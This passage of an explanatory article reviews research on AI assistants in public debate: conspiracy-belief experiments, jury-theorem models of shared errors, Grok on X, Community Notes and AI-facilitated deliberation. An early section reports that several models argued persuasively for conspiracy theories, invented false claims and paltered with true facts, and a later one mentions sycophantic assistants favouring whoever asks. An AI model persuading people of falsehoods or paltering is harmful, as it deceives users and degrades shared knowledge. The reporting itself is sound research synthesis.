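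That approach should work less well just after an event, when there is little evidence to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, first in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy in the first case and 1,042 in the second. Talking to the model about the conspiracy lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 in both cases, compared with talking about something unrelated. A static list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point.

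After the Trump shooting, the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often pointed out how little anyone knew, asked people what would change their minds, or advised them to wait for credible sources. People did not come to trust the official explanation more, which is reasonable because there was hardly any official explanation to trust. They became less sure of a theory that had no support, which is an improvement even if the gunman's motive remains unknown.

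Longer-term results were mixed. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting with the model were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt on his life was being hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan, though they slightly lowered belief in conspiracies in general.

The effect doesn't depend on people's respect for machines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the effect holds even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being recognisable as AI.

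Models can also argue for conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and the share of the model's factual claims that were false when it argued for the theory. The last three models in the table had explicit permission to invent evidence.

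| Model | Argued for | Argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, most of these models were about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and the arguments for it also raised their trust in AI more. Arguing against the theory was more effective only at producing very large shifts, with 16% of people changing their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the model argued for it.

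GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories, but in early 2026 most of the leading developers had not done so.

A simple instruction to use only accurate claims cut GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracies by about two-thirds and hardly affected its success at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. In the rest, it argued for the theory with mostly accurate facts and was 64% as effective as the standard model. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, and checking each claim won't expose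 it.

Persuaders seem to rely less on misleading but true statements when they are free to lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses 3,563 conversations in which AI models and people argued for true or false positions. Only 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones. According to the paper, misleading statements are harder to spot than false ones, so the real number may be higher.

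The damage was reversible, at least straight away. After the unrestricted GPT-4o had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants got this correction automatically, but people outside the experiment would first have to notice that they needed it.

### The asker, the opponent and the onlooker

These experiments measured different people, and none of them recreated Joan and Pete's thread.

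| Experiment | Whose reaction it measured |
|---|---|
| Aslett and colleagues | Asker, using a search engine |
| He and colleagues | Asker |
| *@Grok Is This True?* | Onlooker |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Someone the model argues with in private |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Someone the model argues with in private |
| Costello and colleagues, both studies | Someone the model argues with in private |

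Joan's position is the hardest to study. The closest evidence is from the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, where people who initially disagreed with the model moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, partly because they had further to go. But nobody was watching them, and no opponent had used the model to prove them wrong. Joan might quietly accept the figures and still defend her post, or she might reject them because it was Pete who asked for them.

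Onlookers read a fixed reply instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested single 200-word messages, which shifted opinions by about 7 points, while their conversations shifted them by roughly 50% more. The bare list of facts about the Trump and Kirk shootings had only about a seventh of the conversations' effect. These experiments differed in many ways, but a reply that makes an argument probably affects onlookers more than one that just lists facts.

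*AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), an article on the politics blog LSE USAPP, describes an experiment by Isolde Hegemann that looked more like a real feed. In it, 1,450 Republicans scrolled through invented posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of which were false. Fact-checks reduced engagement with the false posts, and AI fact-checks reduced it most. But people may decline to share a post they still agree with, so lower engagement doesn't necessarily mean they believed the posts less.

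People who ask an AI about a claim also affect onlookers through what they post afterwards. In their last experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had people write a social media post about a theory before and after talking to the model, and say how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though private belief had risen by more than 20.

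People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. The posts were hypothetical, and someone with an anonymous account or a sympathetic audience might be less careful. But if the pattern holds on real platforms, a model that misleads people in private will do less damage to public threads than its effect on their beliefs would suggest.

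## What does theory predict for groups that share a few assistants?

The persuasion experiments measured people one at a time, but a thread is a group. A group can be right more often or less often than its individual members, depending on whether they examine each other's reasons and whether they all make the same mistakes. Psychologists and philosophers studied both questions long before anyone could tag an assistant. Their work suggests that deferring to a good source is often sensible for Pete, but that a group can become less accurate when many of its members defer to the same one.

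### Arguing one-sidedly and judging fairly

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose the *argumentative theory of reasoning*. They argue that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people and to assess their attempts at persuasion, whereas people usually think of it as a tool for working out what is true. Someone who wants to convince others needs reasons for their own view and has little use for reasons against it. Listeners, however, need to tell good arguments from bad ones, because they would believe many falsehoods if they accepted every argument and learn nothing if they rejected them all. The theory therefore predicts that people produce arguments one-sidedly but judge other people's arguments fairly well.

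Some of the best evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must pick the cards that would test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, but groups that discussed it reached 80%. At a 10% solo rate, only 41% of five-person groups would include someone who had already solved it, so the groups probably did more than adopt their best member's answer. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after the others had thoroughly convinced them.

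On this view, one-sidedness can be an efficient division of labour. Rosa doesn't have to look for the case against nuclear energy if Neil will do it, as long as somebody then compares the two cases. Mercier and Sperber admit that this often fails. People defending an opinion treat the other side's arguments as things to rebut. When everyone in a group already agrees, each person adds reasons that nobody challenges, and the shared view hardens. Onlookers are therefore more likely than Joan or Pete to judge the arguments in a public thread fairly.

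Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replies that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people now also use it for reflection and important decisions. If so, Pete could reason his way to a better view alone, using an assistant's answer. Mercier and Sperber concede that other theories make most of the same predictions as theirs. But the dispute about evolution matters little here, because a group can benefit from the difference between arguing and judging however that difference arose.

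Whether that benefit survives depends on which task people give an assistant. If Joan and Pete each ask for the best case for their side and then judge the other's case themselves, this could work better than before, since both cases would probably be stronger. If they write their own arguments and ask an assistant to judge, they might get a fairer hearing than they would give each other. Mercier and Sperber's condition for good judgement is having no personal interest in the outcome, and an assistant has no pride to defend in the thread. But a sycophantic assistant will favour whichever of them asks.

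Outsourcing both tasks is riskier. Mercier and Sperber describe a person thinking alone as both judge and advocate, and a model that assesses its own arguments is in much the same position. If it wrongly treats a fall from 12 deaths to 7 as proof that the limit worked, it will probably accept the same inference when Joan or Pete asks it to check. This matters for questions without a provable answer, which are the ones people argue about longest, but not for the card puzzle, which current assistants can solve and anyone can verify.

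de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, propose a sequence that would keep the judging with people. Each person first thinks without an assistant, then uses one to put their case more clearly, and finally has it raise objections as a rehearsal for the real discussion. They worry that if people consult a model first, they will all start from similar framings and there will be less for the group to compare. The proposal is plausible, but they don't test it, and tagging an assistant in the middle of a thread tends to skip the first step.

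### When deferring is rational

Nobody can judge every argument for themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. If Pete has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, then Pete has good reasons to believe it too, even if he couldn't follow the expert's reasons. Hardwig calls this reliance on other people's evidence *epistemic dependence*.

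His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors on the production of charmed particles. Analysing about a third of the data took one group of 40 physicists and technicians about 60 person-years. No one could have done the whole experiment alone, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how a particular number in the paper was obtained. Hardwig argues that if most modern science counts as knowledge, then either people can know things through others' evidence or the knowledge belongs to the group. He adds that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and that scientists repeat an experiment only when it is important and seems suspicious. People who don't open the links an assistant gives them are therefore behaving much as scientists do.

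Hardwig requires, however, that a chain of deference end with someone who has the evidence. In the speed limit thread, the chain runs from Joan to the assistant, the newspaper, the council and whoever recorded the deaths. A phrase such as "reports say" hides the rest of the chain, and if a source is invented, there may be nobody at the end of it. Pete also needs grounds for thinking the source has done the necessary work. He can reasonably refuse to defer if the source has an interest in the outcome, isn't honest or gives way to social pressure. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for experts, who can test each other's arguments and catch a biased colleague.

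An assistant has no career to lose, so the best grounds for trusting it are probably its track record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the strongest version of this argument. On this view, if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you should replace your judgement with its answer, because mixing the two will make you wrong more often.

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, Pete is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the odds that they are right are (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4) = 6 to 1, or about 86%. If they disagree, the odds that the assistant is right are (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 2.7 to 1, or about 73%. Pete should side with the assistant even when they disagree, but with less confidence than when they agree.

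This is close to Lange's view that an AI's answer should be one weighty reason among others, not a replacement for them. Lange objects to full deference because users may assume a system has already considered everything they know. They may also miss its failures, because it doesn't show hesitation or self-doubt as a human expert might. Current assistants do often hedge, though. Lange thinks people should reconsider deferring when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they know something the system probably missed. Joan's thread could easily meet the first and last of these conditions, since nobody has tested assistants on road deaths in her city, and she might know that the city's most dangerous junction was closed for half the year.

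### How shared errors change a majority

Deferring to a few shared assistants can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 helps explain why. It covers a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

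A *shared error* is a mistake that many people make together because they relied on the same source. Suppose k of the 101 people copy one assistant, which is right with probability a, and the others are each right with probability p. If X is the number of correct votes among those others, the majority is right with probability

a × P(X ≥ 51 − k) + (1 − a) × P(X ≥ 51)

When the assistant is right, it supplies k of the 51 correct votes the group needs. When it is wrong, all 51 must come from people who didn't copy it. These are the results for an assistant that is right 80% of the time:

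| People who copy the assistant | Majority right if others are right 60% of the time | Majority right if others are right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 16% |
| 10 | 96% | 43% |
| 30 | 81% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

In the 60% column, copying makes each of the 30 people who copy more accurate and raises the average person's accuracy from 60% to 66%. Yet the majority's error rate rises from about 2% to 19% because the 30 share a source. If each had consulted a separate source that was also right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

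Among independent sources, an assistant that is right 80% of the time should multiply a reader's odds by 4, and a person who is right 60% of the time should multiply them by 1.5. Four such people who agree should slightly outweigh the assistant, because together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. But when 30 people copy the assistant, its answer gets 30 votes, although its accuracy justifies fewer than four.

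Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, describes how theorists have studied this since long before AI models, by imagining an "opinion leader" whom each voter follows with some probability π. In a very large group whose members are right 60% of the time on their own, a wrong leader loses only if

(1 − π) × 0.6 > 0.5, which means π < 1/6

Below one-sixth, adding people still pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100%, but above it, the group's accuracy settles at the leader's, however many people join. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) likewise notes that when many people in a group follow one source, the group effectively reproduces that source.

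Copying on this scale could be hard to spot from the votes. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is π². At the one-sixth threshold, that correlation is less than 0.03, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible.

### Were people independent before?

These calculations assume a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, equally accurate people, copiers who never overrule the assistant, and a majority vote. Threads rarely hold votes, so the results apply best to the impression a reader gets from counting who is on each side. The calculations also assume that people's errors were independent before they had assistants, which is the most doubtful assumption.

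People's votes were almost certainly not independent before they used the assistant. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that votes can be correlated even if the voters never speak to each other, because they have seen the same evidence or share the same concepts. It calls the conclusion that huge groups become infallible untenable. If 30 of the 101 people used to repeat a newspaper that was right 70% of the time, the majority was right only about 71% of the time, and switching those 30 people to the assistant would raise that to 81%. An assistant does the most harm when it replaces many separate sources, and it may do good when it replaces a single, less accurate one.

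The 45% column is also realistic, because people who do better than chance on most questions may do worse than chance where the available evidence is misleading. A group of 101 gains from having many people copy this assistant when their own accuracy is below about 54%. But pages that mislead people can also mislead an assistant, so its accuracy may fall below 80% on the questions where people most need help.

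Estlund (1994) offers the best theoretical reply in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, arguing that under certain conditions, deferring to opinion leaders can make individuals more accurate without violating independence, and can therefore make the group more accurate too. Opinion leaders can help or harm a group's judgement, depending on how people use them and how many there are. If the 30 copiers split evenly among three assistants whose errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises from 81% to 96%.

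Real assistants probably fall somewhere between three independent sources and one shared source. Grok and Perplexity often disagreed about the same posts, so they don't just duplicate each other. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A user wouldn't know in advance which model was best, so a vote might still beat picking one at random. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 language models, also argues that a larger panel can't remove all the error when the models tend to fail on the same cases.

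This should affect how people interpret agreement in a thread. Suppose ten people, each right 60% of the time, independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question where both answers were equally likely beforehand. Their answer is right about 98% of the time. If all ten copied the assistant, their answer is right 80% of the time, the same as the assistant's. The posts could look the same in both cases. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make the related point that when several AI systems agree, their agreement looks the same whether they are all right or all wrong.

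Sasahara and colleagues also show that some disagreement is normal in a group that is working well. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers take each side in about 61% of cases. A two-to-one split among three assistants therefore doesn't mean that the question is hopeless. Even when all three agree, the user should still check whether their answers came from the same page.

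### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

A group can also catch shared errors by checking the evidence, but with assistants, evidence can take much longer to check than to produce. Mercier and Sperber compare human communication with signals in nature that are hard to fake, such as a deer's antlers, which only a strong animal can grow. Most human statements carry no such proof, so listeners have to judge both the speaker and the message. A list of 20 sources used to be weak evidence of effort, but an assistant can now produce one in a minute or so. If a reader needs two minutes to check each source, the whole list takes 40 minutes, so Pete could post a second list long before Joan finished checking the first.

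The obvious compromise is to check a few at random. If b of 20 citations are bad, the chance that checking three will find at least one is

1 − C(20 − b, 3) ÷ C(20, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n.

| | 6 of 20 citations are bad | 1 of 20 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that checking 3 finds a bad one | 68% | 15% |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | 7 | 19 |
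| Chance that any one unchecked citation is bad | 30% | 5% |

Spot checks therefore become less informative as citations improve. If a reader checks three of an answer's 20 citations and all three are good, that is decent evidence that the answer doesn't have six bad ones, because an answer with six would pass only 32% of the time. But the check can hardly distinguish one bad citation from none, because an answer with one would pass 85% of the time. Missing a single bad citation also matters less, because a reader who relies on an unchecked citation has a 5% chance of being misled, compared with 30% when six are bad.

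That is true on average, but the one bad citation may be the one the argument depends on. Pete would learn more by opening the link beside "the limit saved lives" than by checking three citations at random.

Assistants can also reduce the work of checking. Joan could give Pete's 20 links to another assistant and ask which pages fail to support his claims, and a simple program can find most of the dead links. This could close much of the gap, especially for citation support, where the checker only has to compare a sentence with a page. It would help less with a false claim that both assistants accept, or with good evidence that neither found.

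Better citations also give each reader less reason to check, even though a single check could help everyone who receives the same error.

### If chatbots become the default source

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects reliance on chatbots to grow as they improve. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a talk in which he said that they could become a default source of facts within a decade, though he doesn't think this outcome is inevitable or necessarily desirable. The forecast applies to "virtually all" straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office, while contested questions would still need journalists. Narayanan expects common errors to become rarer as models gain better tools for searching and analysing data, and he compares the change to Wikipedia's rise from a distrusted website to one that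 many people treat as authoritative. A Pew survey in 2026 found that 10% of Americans already use chatbots as a "truth oracle".

In the jury theorem, this would be close to the bottom row of the table, where everyone copies and the group is as accurate as the assistant. That isn't necessarily bad, because an assistant that was right 99% of the time would beat the 98% that 101 independent people achieve, and would save each person a lot of work. But on the remaining 1% of questions, everyone would be wrong together, and few people would have a different answer that might make them check again.

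A shared source does have the advantage that one correction can reach everyone who uses it. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) describes how assistants had been citing the Ballot Brief, a one-man election guide that contained errors. The Washington Post found some of those errors in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited the site far less often after the Post raised the issue, and Copilot cited it less once the story ran, although Claude cited it more. Nobody could have corrected thousands of voters one at a time. But the correction began with reporters who checked the site for themselves, and Narayanan warns that AI companies' power over publishers can push payments for journalism below the value it creates.

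## What has happened to public threads and crowd correction so far?

A group can catch a shared error only if some of its members keep objecting and checking. Since Grok arrived in X's public threads in March 2025, researchers have looked at whether people there object and check more or less than before. They have mostly relied on observational data, so they can more easily show that behaviour changed than that Grok caused the change. Researchers have also run randomised experiments with small discussion groups, but the AI in those groups usually behaved very differently from Grok.

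### Who gets insulted

Caramancion sampled 100 replies on X that corrected false claims on five subjects, including vaccines, climate change and elections. Half were in the user's own words, and half tagged Grok, quoted it or cited its judgement. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 corrections in users' own words (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the person who made them, compared with none of the 50 that invoked Grok.

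The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If Grok corrections really drew attacks 6% of the time, the probability of finding no attacks in 50 corrections would be less than 5%.

The bigger problem is that people chose whether to involve Grok. Caramancion counted a request to Grok as a correction even if it only asked whether a claim was true. Someone who writes "You're wrong, and here's why" is an easier target for an angry reader than someone who asks "@grok is this true?" The difference between asserting and asking may therefore explain some of the gap, and people who posted a polite question without tagging anyone might have escaped attack too.

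The sample also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Someone who tags Grok usually gets a reply from Grok itself, and it is unclear from the paper whether that reply counted. If it did, many of the Grok corrections may have had no human replies. Suppose each direct correction drew four human replies, each with a 27% chance of being an attack, which would produce roughly the 72%. If only nine Grok corrections drew a human reply, with one reply each and the same 27% chance of attack, there would be about a 6% chance of finding no attacks.

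People may also have directed their anger at other targets. The study counted only attacks on the person making the correction, so it left out insults aimed at Grok. If Pete tagged Grok and five people used its verdict to call Joan a liar, the study would record Pete's correction as free of attacks.

Caramancion suggests that readers treat a correction through Grok as an outside assessment rather than a personal challenge. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether people corrected more posts because Grok was available, or whether the people they corrected stayed in the thread.

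### Whether Grok ends the conversation

For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. They conclude that users frequently call on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarising debates. In one example, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible. Grok gave Peter Obi a "narrow edge", and another user called anyone who couldn't appreciate "this" an enemy of the nation.

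The evidence for "frequently" is indirect because it comes from the topics of the threads, not from what people asked. A program sorted the threads into 1,112 topics, and political and social controversies dominated the ten largest, but people in a political thread can ask for a translation or a date. Bobek and colleagues classified the requests and found that about three in ten were for verification or debate.

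Migliarini and colleagues also found that Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer replies and 8.3% fewer likes than human posts in the same thread, not counting the thread's first post. This may be because Grok's answers settle disputes, because they end discussions that should have continued, or because most of them interest only the person who asked.

Part of the gap in replies may come from the way the data were counted. A human post that tags Grok usually gets at least one reply, from Grok, whereas Grok's answer gets a reply only if a person decides to write one. The researchers don't say that they corrected for this. Their estimate appears to come from the logarithm of the number of replies:

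1 − e^(−0.47) ≈ 37.5%

Many posts have no replies, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers probably added one to every count before taking logs. A human post whose only reply came from Grok would then score ln 2, or about 0.69, and a Grok post with no replies would score 0. If Grok replied once to two-thirds of the human posts and no human replied to anybody, the average gap would still be about 0.46. But Grok's own answers could account for only about half of the gap in the raw averages, which were 4.48 replies for human posts and 2.55 for Grok's.

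The remaining gap probably exists more because the answers were meant for one person than because they settled disputes. The most common requests were for information, and someone who learns who is in a picture has little reason to reply. Very few people also saw the typical Grok answer. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that people have little reason to engage with Grok because its tone is neutral and it lacks a social identity.

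Some users continue the discussion with Grok rather than with other people. In one thread, a user asked Grok about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, then whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and then whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is a reliable source. Without Grok, the user might have asked the person who raised the subject. Other users move the discussion elsewhere by quoting Grok's answers to their own followers. Users quoted Grok's posts slightly more often than human posts (0.68 times on average, compared with 0.55).

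A Grok post without replies also doesn't mean that the thread has ended, since Joan and Pete can go on arguing under each other's posts. A better test would compare whole threads with and without an answer from Grok. This may be possible on X, because Grok left unanswered more than a third of the posts that called on it in 2025. If it was fairly arbitrary which posts went unanswered, researchers could check whether people argued for longer, or gave more reasons, when Grok didn't answer.

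### Fewer volunteers for Community Notes

Grok's arrival may also have affected Community Notes, X's older system for correcting posts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) summarises evidence that the notes can be of high quality and have a moderately positive effect, reducing the reach of false posts and leading some authors to delete them. The volunteers who write the notes also use the system to argue with one another, by writing in notes visible only to other contributors that no note is needed.

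Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how Grok's launch affected this system. According to Indicator's description of their working paper, they used the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

An estimate like this includes the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time as Grok's launch. The three months before the launch included the inauguration of a new US president, when there was probably an unusual amount to correct, so some decline might have followed anyway. The volunteers also had other reasons to be discouraged. In October 2025 Indicator reported signs of fatigue among them and noted that X never publishes roughly 90% of notes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found a substantial fall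 in proposed notes after the launch, but they say their data don't show that Grok caused it. They suspect that people may use assistants instead of Community Notes.

Bobek and colleagues found no sign that Grok was replacing notes on individual posts. Among posts that people had asked Grok about, those with more Grok requests were neither more nor less likely to have a note requested or to get one that raters found helpful, after the researchers controlled for popularity, subject and other differences. This is compatible with Zhou and Hou's result for two reasons. Every post in the comparison had at least one request to Grok, so the study can't show what happens when there are none. And a volunteer who gives up because Grok seems to be doing the job stops writing notes on every post, including those nobody asked Grok about, so a comparison between posts could miss the effect.

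### What notes cover and Grok doesn't

Most questioned posts had no published note for Grok to replace. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of the posts in their main sample from early 2026 displayed a note when they collected the data. Volunteers had written notes flagging 25.4% of the posts that Grok called false, but only 7.0% of those posts displayed one.

Published notes also arrive late. Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post. Somebody had already asked Grok on 85.7% of the posts that eventually got one. Wack and Warren found that only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one before the first question to Grok. But volunteers had written a note before anybody tagged Grok on 45.5% of the posts that received any note, whether or not it was displayed. Much of the delay comes from waiting for enough raters to agree, and that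 agreement gives a note its credibility.

Notes can reach far more people than Grok answers because X displays them on the post itself. Wack and Warren counted about 30 Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. If each answer got 44 views, the median in spring 2025, those 30 answers would get about 1,300 views in total, while a note on a popular post could reach hundreds of thousands of people. Even a small drop in the number of published notes could therefore deprive more people of a correction than a large number of Grok answers would reach.

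Grok can publicly support an accurate post that people doubt, but Community Notes currently can't. Contributors may classify a post as "not misleading", but X's code prevents any note with that classification from appearing on the post, however highly raters rate it. X displayed none of the 2,981 such notes that contributors wrote on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, even though 60.6% of their ratings were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading. X says in its documentation that it plans to allow such notes to appear eventually.

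### Notes written by AI

X also lets AI bots write Community Notes. In November 2025, eight bots were writing about 10% of the notes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). By Indicator's count, bots wrote an average of 11% of the notes rated helpful that December and about 18% in early January 2026.

Unlike Grok's replies, these notes need approval from human raters before anyone else sees them. A mistake that several models share can still get through, but only if raters who usually disagree all miss it.

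Early results for AI-written notes on X are encouraging. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of seven months of data, found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for every successful correction, compared with 908 for human notes. Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced, though they often complained that a note wasn't needed. But the AI writers may have worked on easier posts. A note on a bitter political dispute can attract hundreds of ratings and still fail, so if people write more of those notes, they will look less efficient even if they write just as well.

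AI notes also waited about as long for a verdict as human ones (a median of 6.0 hours versus 6.3), so the delay seems to come from the raters. The decline in ratings that Zhou and Hou found is therefore more worrying than the decline in notes. AI can fairly easily replace missing writers, but using it to replace raters would undermine the main reason to trust the result.

Rating notes protects readers only if drafts don't circulate before the rating is finished. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, and only some users could see it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim that has since been deleted.

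X has since tried combining human and AI note-writing more closely. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines "Collaborative Notes", which a language model drafts and then revises in response to contributors' comments. This would give volunteers a role other than competing with a model that writes faster. The outcome matters beyond X because Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have adopted systems similar to Community Notes.

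### Experiments where AI mediates

Experiments can show cause, but the best-known ones on AI in political discussion tested it as a mediator that worked on the wording of what people had to say. Argyle and colleagues had an AI suggest rewordings during political conversations. The Decoder reports that this made the conversations better and less divisive but didn't change people's views on policy. Tessler and colleagues built a system that drafts a statement from group members' opinions and revises it after they respond, which helped groups find common ground.

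Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should keep to this kind of role. It would prompt reflection, summarise what people have written and keep discussion civil, but it would not reach conclusions for people or give verdicts as Grok does.

Other mediators try to draw out what group members already know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), each member held different facts relevant to the group's decision. Groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. But more sharing doesn't always lead to a better outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided real money between charities, and AI facilitation didn't significantly improve the main group outcome.

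The best evidence on the quality of arguments comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes talking to an AI, writing alone or watching an unrelated video. People then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. During the seven minutes, the AI asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It had no web search and was supposed to tell anyone who asked for facts to look them up themselves.

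A language model scored each relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, which includes how fully people justify their views and how they treat counterarguments. "I'm against it" scores low. In one high-scoring message, someone accepted that facial recognition has benefits, objected that live scanning catches too many people, and proposed searching with a warrant after a crime instead.

Groups that had talked to the AI scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (d = 0.27). The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone didn't improve the discussion and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, which fits Mercier and Sperber's account of solitary reasoning. Overall, people's opinions moved about equally far in all three conditions, so the AI improved the discussions without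 changing opinions more.

The same model, Google's Gemma 4, talked to the participants and scored their messages, so people may have picked up habits of expression that Gemma scores highly. Its scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages, so this probably doesn't fully explain the results. A more basic limitation is that the index doesn't include accuracy, so a false claim with a careful justification could score well.

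### Experiments where AI adds arguments or evidence

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested something closer to what an assistant does in a public thread. In two experiments with 4,397 people, groups of four or five discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. At two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts and posted one that nobody had mentioned.

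In the first experiment, members of groups with the bot raised or responded to 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and up to 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers introduced it. Labelling the bot as AI made no clear difference. The bot supplied three arguments, so an increase of one or two may come mostly from people responding to those.

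The members didn't necessarily like the result. Participation was no more even, and in the second experiment people felt they had less opportunity to contribute. They also tended to rate the discussion as less representative of different views, even though it contained more arguments. A bot that interrupts three times in ten minutes may simply have been annoying, but the finding is a reason not to assume that people will welcome a broader debate.

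*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, tested an AI that also retrieved evidence. Groups of four discussed Dutch climate policies with two versions of it. One version argued for a viewpoint missing from the group, while the other summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Both drew on the same documents. Most groups became more moderate with the first version, while two of the four groups that used the second moved further in the direction they already leaned.

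This suggests that choosing whose case the evidence supports matters more than supplying it. An assistant that finds sources for whatever a like-minded group already believes could push the group further in that direction. But the study had only 16 participants, all students on one course, who rated the quality of the discussions themselves. It also included no discussions without AI for comparison. The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive.

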